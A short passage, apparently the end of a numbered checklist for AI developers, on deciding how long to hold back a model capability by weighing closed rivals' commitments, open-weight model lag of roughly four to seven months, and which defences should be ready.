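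4. List the closed developers likely to have an equal model within four months, and see whether any of them has made the same commitment.
5. Decide whom the refusal is meant to stop. If rivals' safeguards would also stop those people, use the open-weight lag.
6. Start with four months for a skill that is easy to test automatically and seven or more for long, unfamiliar tasks. Watch whether open-weight models keep improving during the restraint before assuming that followers need longer.
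7. Name the defence that should be ready by then, who is building it and who is paying.
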